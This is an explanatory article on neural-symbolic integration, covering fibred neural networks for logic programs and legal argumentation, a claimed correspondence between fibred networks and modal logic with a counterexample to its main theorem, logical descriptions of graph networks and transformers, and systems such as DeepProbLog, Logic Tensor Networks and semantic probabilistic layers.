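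A conventional logic program would match even(2) with the head even(X + 1), set X to 1, and look up even(1). The fibred network has no neuron for X. Its gate opens at level 5, and the filter examines the statement two levels back. Going back two levels has the same effect as setting X to 1. In *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, Bader and Hitzler describe this as using fibring to control when neurons fire, so that their firing corresponds to term matching.

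### What the construction costs

The method works only for certain programs. Every statement in a clause's body must have a lower level than the head, which rules out even a simple clause such as friend(X, Y) ← friend(Y, X), because friend(Ann, Bob) and friend(Bob, Ann) would each need a lower level than the other. Every variable in the body must also appear in the head, because otherwise a filter would have to search through many possible values. McCarthy's pantry example, "X is a pantry if Y is a kitchen, Z is a dining room and X is between them", breaks this condition because Y and Z appear only in the body. A designer could get around this by defining a relation between all three rooms, "X is the pantry between Y and Z".

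The construction does little for elaboration tolerance either. In the example, statements about even and odd numbers take up every level. To add a third property, such as being prime, we would have to renumber everything so that each property recurs every three levels. The filter for the second clause would then have to look back three levels instead of two, and the filter for the third clause four instead of three. Software could redo the translation automatically, but the old weights would be useless, which is close to what McCarthy complained about. d'Avila Garcez hoped that fibring would help by letting people combine trained networks as modules. That may work for whole networks, but it doesn't help with a numbering that all the modules share.

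Precision is another limitation. A standard 64-bit number has 53 binary digits, enough for about 33 levels in powers of 3. That covers the even and odd numbers up to about 15. The network computes the program's full, infinite meaning only if its neurons work with exact numbers.

In the general design, the fibring function at a gate does the pattern matching itself, returning 1 if a matching instance of the clause exists, and the network around it only combines the results. Bader and colleagues respond that a separate network could do the matching. They sketch small networks for three common cases but leave the general case open. For a head without variables, such as even(0), a neuron fires when n equals a fixed number. For heads that recur at regular intervals, activity moves one step around a ring of neurons each time the counter moves. For heads whose levels are powers of some number, a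 fibring function multiplies a weight by that number at each match.

### Can such a network learn?

Bader and colleagues hoped that standard learning methods would work if each module was simple enough, but they did not train anything. In the same year, d'Avila Garcez wrote that nobody yet knew how to learn first-order programs with neural networks. He thought this was partly because the translation is not "constructive". A network for propositional rules has an identifiable neuron for each statement and identifiable connections for each rule, but the fibred network has no identifiable part for a variable. It is therefore unclear which weights training should adjust to improve a rule about that variable.

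The encoding is also sensitive to small errors, which trained networks usually make but which do little harm in most tasks. If I is off by 0.001, the error is larger than the value of any single statement from level 7 onwards, so those statements can come out true or false at random. In addition, dropping the decimals leaves gradient descent without a useful slope.

A competing approach uses the same kind of encoding without fibring. It feeds the real number into a standard network with smooth activation functions, which backpropagation can train. According to Bader and Hitzler, an algorithm for building these networks from a given program also appeared in 2005, and implementations were under way, while nobody had studied the fibring approach in more detail. The comparison suggests that the ability to represent variables comes mostly from the encoding. Fibring adds a neat way to reuse one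 small circuit for every value of a variable.

### Probabilities in a legal argument

The example of Hal, who takes Carla's insulin, links two different kinds of network. d'Avila Garcez starts from a diagram of arguments in which each arrow means that one argument attacks another. Argument A is that Hal is justified because he was trying to save his life. Two arguments attack A: B, that it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights, and D, that Hal is endangering Carla's life. C, that Hal compensates Carla, attacks both B and D. E, that Carla has plenty of insulin, also attacks D.

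The outcome depends on how important people consider the values behind the arguments, such as life and property, so researchers call this value-based argumentation. *Value-based argumentation frameworks as neural-symbolic learning systems* (Garcez, Gabbay and Lamb, 2005) gives an algorithm that turns such a diagram into a standard neural network. Each argument supports itself through a positive weight and attacks others through negative weights, and the network feeds its outputs back in as inputs until they settle. If three arguments of equal strength attack one another in a circle, with the first attacking the second, the second the third, and the third the first, none of them survives. If the third is too weak to defeat the first, the first survives and defeats the second, so the third survives too.

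In the legal example, the neural network contains A, B and D because the strength of these arguments may change during a debate, and the network can learn their strength. Whether Carla has plenty of insulin and whether Hal can replace it in time are matters of probability, so C and E go into Bayesian networks. The attack arrows determine where to join the two kinds of network. C attacks B, so one fibring function subtracts the probability of C from the activation of B. C and E both attack D, so another subtracts the probability of C given E from the activation of D.

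As a simplified example, suppose A, B and D have activations of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and every weight has a size of 1. Without the Bayesian networks, the potential for A is 1 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.7, so Hal is not justified. With them, if the probability of C is 0.4 overall and 0.5 given E, B falls to 0.5 and D to 0.3. The potential for A becomes 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so Hal is justified.

A link can have a clear meaning and still model the situation poorly. The subtraction equates 0.1 of probability with 0.1 of activation, and nothing in the example justifies this. The function for D also uses the probability that Hal can replace the insulin if Carla has plenty, even when she probably has very little.

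Gabbay and Williamson handle the same dispute with Bayesian networks alone. They represent each argument as a small network in which one statement supports or attacks another, and use arrows between these networks to represent attacks between arguments. They also define when the causes and probabilities at different levels are consistent. The fibring of neural and Bayesian networks has no comparable check.

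Later work on argumentation put more of the knowledge into training. *Neural-Symbolic Probabilistic Argumentation Machines* (Riveret, Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) proposes training restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn a probability distribution, on data labelled with the arguments that explain them. The labels act as constraints inside the machine.

### Links that people write by hand

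In all these cases, a person wrote the linking function and chose in advance what the numbers on either side of it would mean. In their commentary on Smolensky, Prince and Pinker objected that researchers often wired networks by hand to get the right behaviour. A symbolic theory then supplied the reason for the wiring, and the network contributed little to the explanation. The objection applies to the even and odd network, which follows rules about numbers because its designers translated those rules into gates and filters.

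A mistake in the paper shows how much depends on the encoding. Bader and colleagues state that the filter for the odd clause looks back one level, but by their own numbering it should look back three. One level back from odd(1), at level 4, is even(1), but the clause requires even(0). A network built as printed would settle just as smoothly, but it would classify a number as odd exactly when it is even. The arithmetic would not reveal the error, because only the numbering determines which statement each level stands for.

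To scale beyond small examples, the method would have to learn the linking function together with the encoding that gives it meaning. For the logic program, training would have to find the clauses, a numbering of the statements, and how far back each filter looks. For the legal case, it would have to find which arguments attack which and how much a given probability should weaken an argument. Accurate predictions would not show that training had succeeded, because many combinations of encoding and function can produce the same outputs. In January 2004, d'Avila Garcez proposed a stricter test, in which the fibring is appropriate if fibring the logics extracted from the two networks gives the same logic as the one extracted from the fibred network. The test requires a way of extracting logic that is sound, complete and fast enough for large networks, and in 2005 he listed this among the main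 problems still to solve.

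## What has been proved about fibred networks and modal logic?

The designers of the even and odd network decided what each number meant before they wrote the links, but El Harzli and colleagues don't need to do this. They start from any fibred network, whatever its fibring functions compute, and look for a formula that is true exactly when the network accepts its input. The formula belongs to a fibred modal logic, and the worlds in its models are the vectors (lists of numbers) that occur while the network runs.

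Their main theorem is that such a formula always exists, and two further theorems extend this result to graph neural networks, graph attention networks and transformer encoders. But the main theorem has a small counterexample, given below. The part that rewrites other networks as fibred networks does not depend on the main theorem.

### Running a tree of networks

In the new definition, a fibring architecture is a tree. Each node specifies a network's layers and activation functions, but not its weights. Each edge from a parent to a child is labelled with the layer at which the parent pauses and the positions in that layer that the child's output will fill. In the 2004 definition by d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay, the child could replace only a single neuron.

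A fibred network of this kind runs as follows.

1. The parent runs up to the layer on its first edge and pauses.
2. The fibring function takes the parent's vector at that layer and returns the child's weights and the child's input.
3. The child runs on this input. If it has children of its own, it pauses for them in the same way.
4. The child's output overwrites the listed positions in the parent's vector, and the other positions stay as they were.
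5. The parent resumes, and pauses again if it has another child. The whole network accepts the input if the final output is above 0.

A small example uses a root network with two input bits. Its first layer copies the bits, and its output neuron adds them and subtracts 1. The activation function is truncated ReLU, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. On its own, the root therefore returns 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three inputs.

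The root has one child, which computes the same thing. The fibring function passes the root's two bits to the child and always gives it the same weights. The child's output then overwrites the root's second bit. With the input (1, 0), the child returns 0, the root's vector stays (1, 0), and the root outputs 0. With (1, 1), the child and the root both return 1. The child is redundant, but it keeps the logic simple.

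### Turning vectors into worlds

El Harzli and colleagues attach a Kripke model to each point in the tree where a network starts or pauses. Every vector that can occur at that point becomes a world. In the example, the root's inputs give four worlds and the child's inputs give another four. A collection of such models is compatible with the network if it meets three conditions:

- At the root's input, the basic statement pₖ is true at a world exactly when bit k of its vector is 1.
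- One world is accessible from another exactly when the rest of that network returns the same output for both vectors.
- The function between the models follows the computation, so the world for a root input leads to the world for the input that the child then receives.

Accessibility works much as it did for the guard, who could not tell some situations apart. One world is accessible from another when the child returns the same output for both. The child returns 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for everything else, so (1, 1) is accessible only from itself, while (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are all accessible from one another. A box at the child means "for every input that would have produced the same child output".

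### The recursive formula

The formula starts from the root network alone. Each vector of 0s and 1s that the root accepts gets a description of which bits are 1 and which are 0, and joining these descriptions with "or" gives φ. The root in the example accepts only (1, 1), so φ is p₁ ∧ p₂. If it also accepted (1, 0), φ would be (p₁ ∧ p₂) ∨ (p₁ ∧ ¬p₂).

If the tree F consists of the root alone, φ is the whole formula. If the root has children v₁ to vₖ, with subtrees F₁ to Fₖ, the formula is

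ψ(φ, F) = □ᵥ₁ψ(φ, F₁) ∧ … ∧ □ᵥₖψ(φ, Fₖ).

The same φ is used at every level of the tree. Each box also has a layer number, which the example does not need. To evaluate a box, one follows the function to the child's model and checks every world accessible from there, just as evaluating □Kp required moving from the model of time to the model of knowledge.

Theorem 4.5 of the paper says that for every root network N there is a formula φ such that

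M, wₓ ⊨ ψ(φ, F) if and only if ⟨N, F, f⟩ accepts x.

Here x is any input of 0s and 1s, f is any collection of fibring functions that fits the tree, M is any compatible model, and wₓ is the world for x. The symbol ⊨ means the formula is true at that world. Since φ depends only on the root, the same φ has to work for every choice of fibring functions.

The formula for the example is □ᵥ(p₁ ∧ p₂), and it gives the right answer for all four inputs.

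| Root input | Child's output | Accessible worlds in the child's model | Is □ᵥ(p₁ ∧ p₂) true? | Fibred network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | yes | accepts |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | no | rejects |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | no | rejects |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | no | rejects |

### A child that ignores its input

The theorem covers every choice of fibring functions, so it should still hold if the child network's weights change. The following check is independent of the paper.

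If the fibring function gives the child weights of 0 and a bias of 1, the child returns 1 for every input. The root's second bit then always becomes 1, so the fibred network accepts (1, 0) and (1, 1) and rejects the other two inputs. The root and the tree have not changed, so the formula is still □ᵥ(p₁ ∧ p₂).

All four inputs now give the same child output, so all four worlds in the child's model are accessible from one another. One of them is (0, 0), where p₁ ∧ p₂ is false. The box formula is therefore false for every input, including the two that the network accepts.

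A different φ would not help. The fibring function returns the same child every time, so one compatible model serves all four inputs. Each input leads to a world from which the same four worlds are accessible, so any formula □ᵥφ has the same truth value whichever input is given. But the network accepts two of the inputs and rejects the other two, so the theorem as stated is false under the usual meaning of the box.

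The induction step of the proof wrongly assumes that a boxed formula can be evaluated by checking the inner formula only at the world where the jump lands. This works when the inner formula has the same truth value at every world accessible from that world. The first child meets this condition, but the constant child does not.

A repair seems possible, because the compatible models also contain worlds for the root's vector after the child's output has gone in. Two of these worlds are accessible from each other if the root returns the same output for both. If the basic statements at these worlds matched the bits of the vectors, a box over them would give the right answer with either child. But the formula would then mean little more than "the root accepts the vector it has after the child has run".

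Sony AI (2026), which lists the paper among its ICLR contributions, overstates the correspondence for fibred networks in general by calling it rigorous and exact.

### How much does the formula explain?

Even where the formula and the network agree, the formula contains little information about the network. It records which inputs the root accepts and the tree's shape, but not the child's weights. The two children in the example therefore have the same formula although they make the network behave differently, and any difference between them has to come from the model.

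To construct a compatible model, El Harzli and colleagues run the fibred network on every possible input of 0s and 1s and collect the vectors at each pause. They then compare the outputs to decide which worlds are accessible from which. So no one can evaluate the formula in this model until they have run the network on every input they might ask about. With the guard, by contrast, a person could write down both models from what they knew about the door and then use the formula to work out something new.

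The formula φ can also be very long, because with n input bits it may have to list up to 2ⁿ cases, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits. Some lists can be shortened, as when (p₁ ∧ p₂) ∨ (p₁ ∧ ¬p₂) reduces to p₁. But if the root accepts an input exactly when an odd number of its 20 bits are 1, the list has 524,288 cases, and no two of them can be merged.

Another difficulty is that φ only lists how the root responds to 0s and 1s, but a child's output can be in between. If the child in the example returned 0.5, the root would receive (1, 0.5) and return 0.5, which counts as accepting. φ has no entry for (1, 0.5).

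### Graph networks as fibred networks

The paper's other main result rewrites familiar kinds of network as fibred ones. A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule with its atoms as nodes and its bonds as edges. Each node starts with a vector of features, and each layer updates it using the node's own vector and those of its neighbours. In symbols, the update for node u is

xᵤˡ = σ(Bˡxᵤˡ⁻¹ + Σ Aˡxᵥˡ⁻¹ + bˡ),

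where the sum runs over the neighbours v, and A and B are tables of weights. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, mention uses from recommendation systems to predicting the properties of molecules.

In a chain of three nodes, a–b–c, each node holds one bit. If A and B are 1, the bias is 0, and the activation function is truncated ReLU, then each layer gives a node the value 1 if the node or a neighbour had the value 1. If only c starts with a 1, b also has a 1 after one layer, and a does too after two layers.

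The final value at a depends on the values of a and b after the first layer. The first-layer value of a depends on the starting bits of a and b, and the first-layer value of b depends on the starting bits of a, b and c. Written out, these dependencies form a tree, which El Harzli and colleagues use as the fibring architecture.

| Level of the tree | Nodes of the graph | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom, under a | a, b | 0, 0 |
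| Bottom, under b | a, b, c | 0, 0, 1 |
| Middle | a, b | 0, 1 |
| Top | a | 1 |

The tree has eight nodes although the graph has three, because a graph node appears in the tree each time the computation uses it. On the way down, the fibring functions supply the features of neighbouring nodes and the weights of the correct layer. On the way up, each child's output fills its place in the parent's vector, and the parent combines the results.

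Theorem 5.1 states that this construction works for any graph attention network, any graph and any node. The fibred network at a receives only a's own bit as input. The information that c has a 1 enters through the fibring functions, so changing c's bit changes those functions but not the tree or the root network. The fibring functions here mostly look up data and weights rather than carry a rule that somebody has chosen.

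A graph attention network multiplies each neighbour's contribution by a coefficient, here computed with hard attention. Suppose each node's score is its bit. When b is updated, a and b score 0 and c scores 1, so the coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, and b receives the value 1. At each place where the network combines values, the tree has an extra child that takes the results from the other children, computes the scores and returns the weighted sum.

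A transformer encoder is then a graph attention network on a complete graph, where every token is connected to every other. This graph does not represent the order of the tokens, so the encoder adds a position vector to each token's vector.

The tree for a transformer grows exponentially with the number of layers. With s tokens, each node has s children, not counting the extra ones for attention, so L layers produce sᴸ nodes at the bottom. For 100 tokens and six layers, that is a trillion nodes. The transformer computes only 600 token vectors because it reuses each one. The rewriting is therefore useful in a proof but impractical for running a transformer.

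### What the results leave out

The theorems about these networks assume binary features (0s and 1s), rational weights, truncated ReLU activation and hard attention. Rational weights are a mild condition, since every number a computer stores is rational, but the other conditions exclude most networks in use. Language models represent tokens with continuous vectors, use activation functions that keep rising above 1, and have soft attention, which gives every visible token at least a little weight. The theorem is also about encoders, whereas most models that generate text are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

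Theorem 5.2 combines the rewriting with the correspondence to logic. It states that, for a given attention network, graph and node, there is a single formula that is correct for all possible features. Its proof relies on Theorem 4.5, so the proof fails as written. Theorem 5.2 may still be true, because the trees it uses have a special form.

For one fixed graph, some logical description always exists. The chain's three bits give eight possible inputs. The network accepts node a for all of them except 0, 0, 0, so the formula "a, b or c has a 1" describes it completely. One could describe any classifier with a fixed number of input bits by listing the inputs it accepts, whether or not it involves fibring. The fibred formula was meant to add a structure that follows the network's own computation.

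### One formula for every graph

A description is uniform if one formula covers all graphs, and non-uniform if the formula may change with the graph. The network in the chain example has a simple uniform description. If accessible worlds are neighbouring nodes, p ∨ ◇p ∨ ◇◇p is true at a node exactly when some node within two steps has a 1. This formula stays the same if we add a fourth node to the chain or replace the chain with a graph of a thousand nodes, whereas the fibred description would need a new tree.

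*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) proves that every graph neural network with rational weights and truncated ReLU has a uniform description, meaning a single formula that works for graphs of every size. The formulas use Presburger quantifiers, which can compare numbers of nodes. For example, #red − #blue ≥ 1 means that a node has more red neighbours than blue ones. First-order logic cannot express this for neighbourhoods of every size, but one layer of a graph network can compute it by adding 1 for each red neighbour and subtracting 1 for each blue one.

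The proof works because only finitely many values can occur in such a network. Suppose a layer adds ⅓ for each neighbour with a 1. The sum has no upper limit, but truncated ReLU turns everything above 1 into 1, so the only possible values are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Each value has its own formula. The value is ⅔ if exactly two neighbours have a 1, and 1 if at least three do. The formulas for the next layer count how many neighbours have each of these values, and so on up to the output.

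The argument fails with irrational weights. In a directed graph, a layer could add √2 for each outgoing neighbour and subtract 1 for each incoming one. The result could then take infinitely many values between 0 and 1, which no finite list of formulas could cover.

This is a much stronger description than the fibred one. Benedikt and colleagues compute the formula from the weights, without running the network on any graph, and the formula contains everything needed to predict the output. But the formula can be long. For example, a layer that adds a millionth for each neighbour has 1,000,001 possible values.

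Cuenca Grau and colleagues get simpler logics by restricting how networks count. A bounded graph network counts copies of the same vector only up to a cap. With a cap of 2, a node can distinguish between no red neighbours, one, and at least two, but not between two and five. With these caps, different ways of gathering information match different logics exactly.

| What a node can take into account | Matching logic |
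|---|---|
| Which vectors its neighbours have, but not how many | Basic modal logic |
| How many neighbours have each vector, up to a cap | Graded modal logic, which can say "in at least k accessible worlds" |
| The same, plus how many nodes in the whole graph have each vector, up to a cap | Graded modal logic that can also say "in at least k worlds overall" |
| How many neighbours and how many non-neighbours have each vector, up to a cap | First-order logic with counting and only two variables |

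In each match, every formula of the logic has a network that computes it, and every network computes some formula of the logic. To get from networks to formulas, Cuenca Grau and colleagues show that if no formula up to a certain complexity distinguishes two nodes, the network doesn't either. Nodes that these formulas can't distinguish form finitely many groups, so a finite formula can list the groups that the network accepts.

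Even these lists can be enormous. For one input bit and a network that ignores how many neighbours have a given vector, the upper bound on the number of different vectors is 2 at the start, 8 after one layer and 2,048 after two. After three layers, the bound has more than 600 digits. A real network may produce far fewer vectors, but some uniform formulas would clearly be too long for a person to read.

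El Harzli and colleagues point out that the work on bounded networks also gives a non-uniform result for ordinary graph networks. If no node has more than k neighbours, a cap of k changes nothing, so one first-order formula covers the infinitely many graphs of that kind, whereas each fibred formula covers one graph. Fibring therefore gives the weakest of the three descriptions of plain graph networks, even if its theorem can be repaired.

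### Attention and open problems

El Harzli and colleagues say that finding uniform descriptions of graph attention networks and transformer encoders is still an open problem, and they hope fibring can help.

A month before the fibring paper appeared, Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues (2025) had come closer with a different method in *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic*. They study graph transformers, where every node can attend to every other, and GPS-networks, which also pass information along the edges. Their results hold for soft attention and for the kind of hard attention used in the fibring paper.

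With floating-point numbers, which real computers use, GPS-networks can express exactly the same properties as graded modal logic with counting over the whole graph. Graph transformers match a simpler logic that can describe a node's own features and count nodes in the whole graph, but cannot refer to edges. Both results are uniform, meaning that the same formula or network works for graphs of every size. With exact real numbers, Ahvonen and colleagues prove matches only for properties that first-order logic can express. Over the whole graph, the logics can then express only that some node has a property, not how many do.

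The programme of a workshop on logic and neural networks at FLOC (2026) included this work and another talk on graph networks that gather information from all nodes. As of October 2026, no paper seems to have extended or corrected the fibring correspondence.

El Harzli and colleagues suggest finding what the fibred formulas for different inputs have in common and merging them into one formula. The vectors they collect for a graph neural network are closely related to the set of values that Benedikt and colleagues use. That set is finite, which might make the merging possible. This would only recover a known result for graph neural networks, but it could give a new one for attention. El Harzli and colleagues also compare the idea with interpretability research that splits a network's computation into separate steps, and they hope that common patterns in the formulas will reveal rules the network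 has learned.

The formulas themselves probably don't contain such rules. Each formula consists of copies of the root's list of accepted inputs with boxes in front of them, so two formulas with the same root differ only in the shape of the tree. Any rules the network has learned in its other layers would have to appear in the models, as patterns in what vectors occur and which of them lead to the same output.

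## How do working systems connect neural networks through logic?

The systems researchers have tested experimentally connect networks through a written rule rather than a fibring function. Each network outputs values with predefined meanings, such as the probability that an image shows a 3, and logic combines or restricts these values. None of these systems is a fibred network in the 2004 sense, because no network sets another's weights and takes back its output. The systems differ in what the networks pass on and where the logic is applied.

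| System | What the network passes on | Where the logic acts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Probabilities | In a program that calls the networks |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Degrees of truth | In the training loss |
| Semantic probabilistic layers | Weights for the permitted combinations of labels | In the output layer |
| Driving detectors with a solver | Labels and confidence scores | In a correction step after the network |
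| AlphaProof | Proof steps in a formal language | In a separate proof checker |

### DeepProbLog and the sum of two digits

ProbLog is a programming language that attaches probabilities to facts, for instance 0.1 to "there is a burglary", and calculates how likely their conclusions are. *DeepProbLog* (2018) extended it so that a neural network can supply the probabilities. In the standard example, the program receives two images of handwritten digits and returns their sum. One line declares that a network reads an image and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. The other line is the rule that Z is the sum of images X and Y if X shows N₁, Y shows N₂, and Z = N₁ + N₂.

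In *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues compare such a declaration to a contract. Any network that turns an image into a digit can satisfy it, and the rest of the program stays the same.

Suppose the classifier for the first image gives the digits 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the classifier for the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The program multiplies the probabilities for each pair of digits.

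| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.28 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 4 |

Two pairs add up to 3, so a sum of 3 has a probability of 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46. All the uncertainty comes from the classifiers, since the rule for addition is exact.

The training data contain pairs of images and their sums, but no labels for single digits. If the correct sum is 3, the loss is −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78. Knowing the sum revises the probability of each digit. The pair 1 and 2 now has a probability of 0.28/0.46 ≈ 0.61, and the pair 2 and 1 has the remaining 0.39. Each classifier computes a score for every digit and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a digit's score is that digit's current probability minus its revised one.

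| Classifier | Digit | Current probability | Revised probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| First image | 2 | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Second image | 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Second image | 2 | 0.40 | 0.61 | −0.21 |

Gradient descent moves each score against its slope, so both classifiers shift some probability from 1 to 2. If we apply one step of size 1 directly to the scores, the first classifier gives 0.66 and 0.34, the second gives almost exactly 0.5 for each, and the probability of the correct sum rises to 0.50. In practice, backpropagation carries the slopes further back and changes the classifiers' weights.

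This pair alone cannot show which image is the 1, but other pairs can. A sum of 0 means that both images show 0. Once the classifiers recognise 0, a sum of 1 helps them recognise 1, and so on.

In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) used a single network for both images and compared the system with a plain network that predicts the sum directly. They varied the amount of training data and measured accuracy on new images.

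| Task | Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single digits | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Two single digits | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| Two single digits | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

The plain network had to learn addition from examples, while DeepProbLog received the rule from its programmers. So the experiment measures how much a correct rule helps, and the rule helped most when data were scarce. The 67.2% is unreliable, with a spread of 25 percentage points. The rule also helped with bad data. When random numbers replaced 60% of the training sums, DeepProbLog still reached 92.9%, while the plain network fell to 52.7%.

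The network trained on single digits also worked in the program for two-digit numbers, with 93.4% accuracy and no further training. This is about what one would expect if misread digits were the only source of error. An accuracy of 97.2% on pairs of digits implies about 98.6% per digit, which gives 94.5% for four digits. At that rate, the system would add two ten-digit numbers correctly only about 75% of the time, even though its rule for addition would still be correct.

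A program can also leave a step for a network to learn. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a sorting program that repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, and let a network learn when to swap them. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the program correctly sorted all 32 test lists of 64 numbers. That is a small test, but the result makes sense because the network only compares two numbers at a time and the program handles the rest of the sorting.

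Training on sums does not always teach the network to read digits. In a variant where the sum was given as a third image, the network learned to read every image as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. Manhaeve and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the loss that penalised the network for giving the same answer for every image.

### Rules in the training loss

Logic Tensor Networks apply their rules only during training. In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) use a neural network to compute each predicate's degree of truth, between 0 and 1. They recommend computing "not a" as 1 − a, "a and b" as ab, "a or b" as a + b − ab, and "if a then b" as 1 − a + ab.

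A rule can link two networks in this way. For the rule that every parent is older than their children, one network could estimate from two photographs whether the first person is a parent of the second, and another could estimate whether the first person is older. If they return 0.9 for "parent" and 0.2 for "older", the rule's truth value for this pair is 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28.

To get the truth of "for every", the system combines the values a₁ to aₙ from n examples:

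1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

The number p, which is at least 1, sets how much the lowest truth values count. If four pairs of people have truth values of 1, 1, 1 and 0.28, the result is 0.82 (the average) when p = 1 and 0.64 when p = 2. It approaches the lowest value, 0.28, as p grows.

The loss is 1 minus the combined truth of all the rules. If this is the only rule and p = 2, the loss is 0.36, with slopes of 0.40 for "parent" and −0.45 for "older". Gradient descent therefore lowers the "parent" output and raises the "older" output. The rule doesn't determine which network was wrong, so the system also needs labelled examples, which it treats as further rules. After training, the two networks run separately and the rule no longer affects them.

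This makes the rule a soft constraint, with a very limited guarantee. A loss of 0 means that every rule is fully true for every training example. A higher loss still limits how false a rule can be for a single training example, but the limit gets weaker as the number of examples grows. With p = 2 and four pairs, a loss of 0.023 means the rule's truth is at least 0.95 for every pair. With 1,000 pairs, the same loss allows the rule's truth to be 0.28 for one pair if it is 1 for all the others. Even a loss of 0 guarantees nothing about new inputs. Converting degrees of truth to definite answers can also break a rule that was partly true. If a pair gets 0.6 for "parent" and 0.4 for "older", the rule has a truth of 0.64. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the networks' answers are "parent" and "not older", which breaks the rule.

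The way a rule is written also matters, because versions that are equivalent in classical logic can give different degrees of truth. Suppose a rule covers only two of three objects, which satisfy it to degrees of 0.7 and 0.8, and "for every" is computed as an average. Restricting the rule to those two objects gives 0.75. Writing it as "if the rule covers the object, then …" gives 0.83, because the rule counts as fully true for the third object.

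Despite these limits, soft constraints are popular because researchers can add them to almost any network. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the formulas above to business processes such as loan applications. However, Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, warn that a trained network may still violate the rules included in its loss.

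### Rules in the output layer

A hard constraint removes this possibility. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a network's last layer with one that computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here x is the input and y is a complete combination of labels. The layer starts from q, which gives each combination a probability without considering the rules. It multiplies q by c, which is 1 if the combination satisfies the rules and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of these products over all combinations, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

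Suppose a detector gives a traffic light independent probabilities of 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "green", and the rule is that a light cannot be both.

| Combination | q | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.18 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Green only | 0.08 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 1 | 0.07 |

The layer is guaranteed to give every combination that breaks a rule a probability of exactly 0. This holds for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data, as long as some permitted combination has a q above 0. The permitted answer can be wrong, though. If the light is green, the layer still outputs "red only".

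One version of the layer comes close to fibring. Ahmed and colleagues translate the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the traffic light, the circuit could have one branch for each of the three permitted combinations, and the neural network would set the branches' weights for each new image. The circuit couldn't produce "red and green" with any weights, because it would have no branch for that combination. As in fibring, activity in one part sets the weights of another, and here every branch has a logical meaning. But the second part is a circuit that people derived from rules, and its output doesn't return to the network.

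Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer on three tasks with the semantic loss, a soft constraint that rewards the network for a high Z during training. In two, the network had to find the best path across a small grid or a map from the game Warcraft II, and the rules required the path to be connected. In the third, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others.

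| Task | Method | Exactly right | Obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path on a 4 × 4 grid | No rules | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| | Semantic loss | 28.5% | 75.2% |
| | Probabilistic layer | 37.6% | 100% |
| Path on a 12 × 12 map | No rules | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| | Semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| | Probabilistic layer | 78.2% | 100% |
| Sushi ranking | No rules | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| | Semantic loss | 15.0% | 69.8% |
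| | Probabilistic layer | 20.8% | 100% |

The layer was the most accurate in every task, but following the rules was clearly easier than finding the right answer. On the small grid, 62% of its answers followed the rules but were wrong. On the game maps, many of the wrong paths were almost as good as the best one.

The guarantee explains only part of the better accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with another that also always obeys the rules, using twelve datasets with hierarchies of labels, such as "cat" under "animal". On eleven of them, theirs predicted an example's full set of labels correctly clearly more often. This advantage probably comes from its ability to learn which labels tend to occur together.

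### Soft and hard constraints on driving detectors

ROAD-R is a dataset for testing both kinds of constraint on the same detectors. It has 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, with boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box has some of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (*ROAD-R*, 2022) added 243 requirements in propositional logic. For example, a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left (*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). The requirements permit about five million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

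Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors without the requirements. More than 90% of the detectors' predictions broke at least one requirement, at every cut-off the researchers used for accepting a label. All six sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green.

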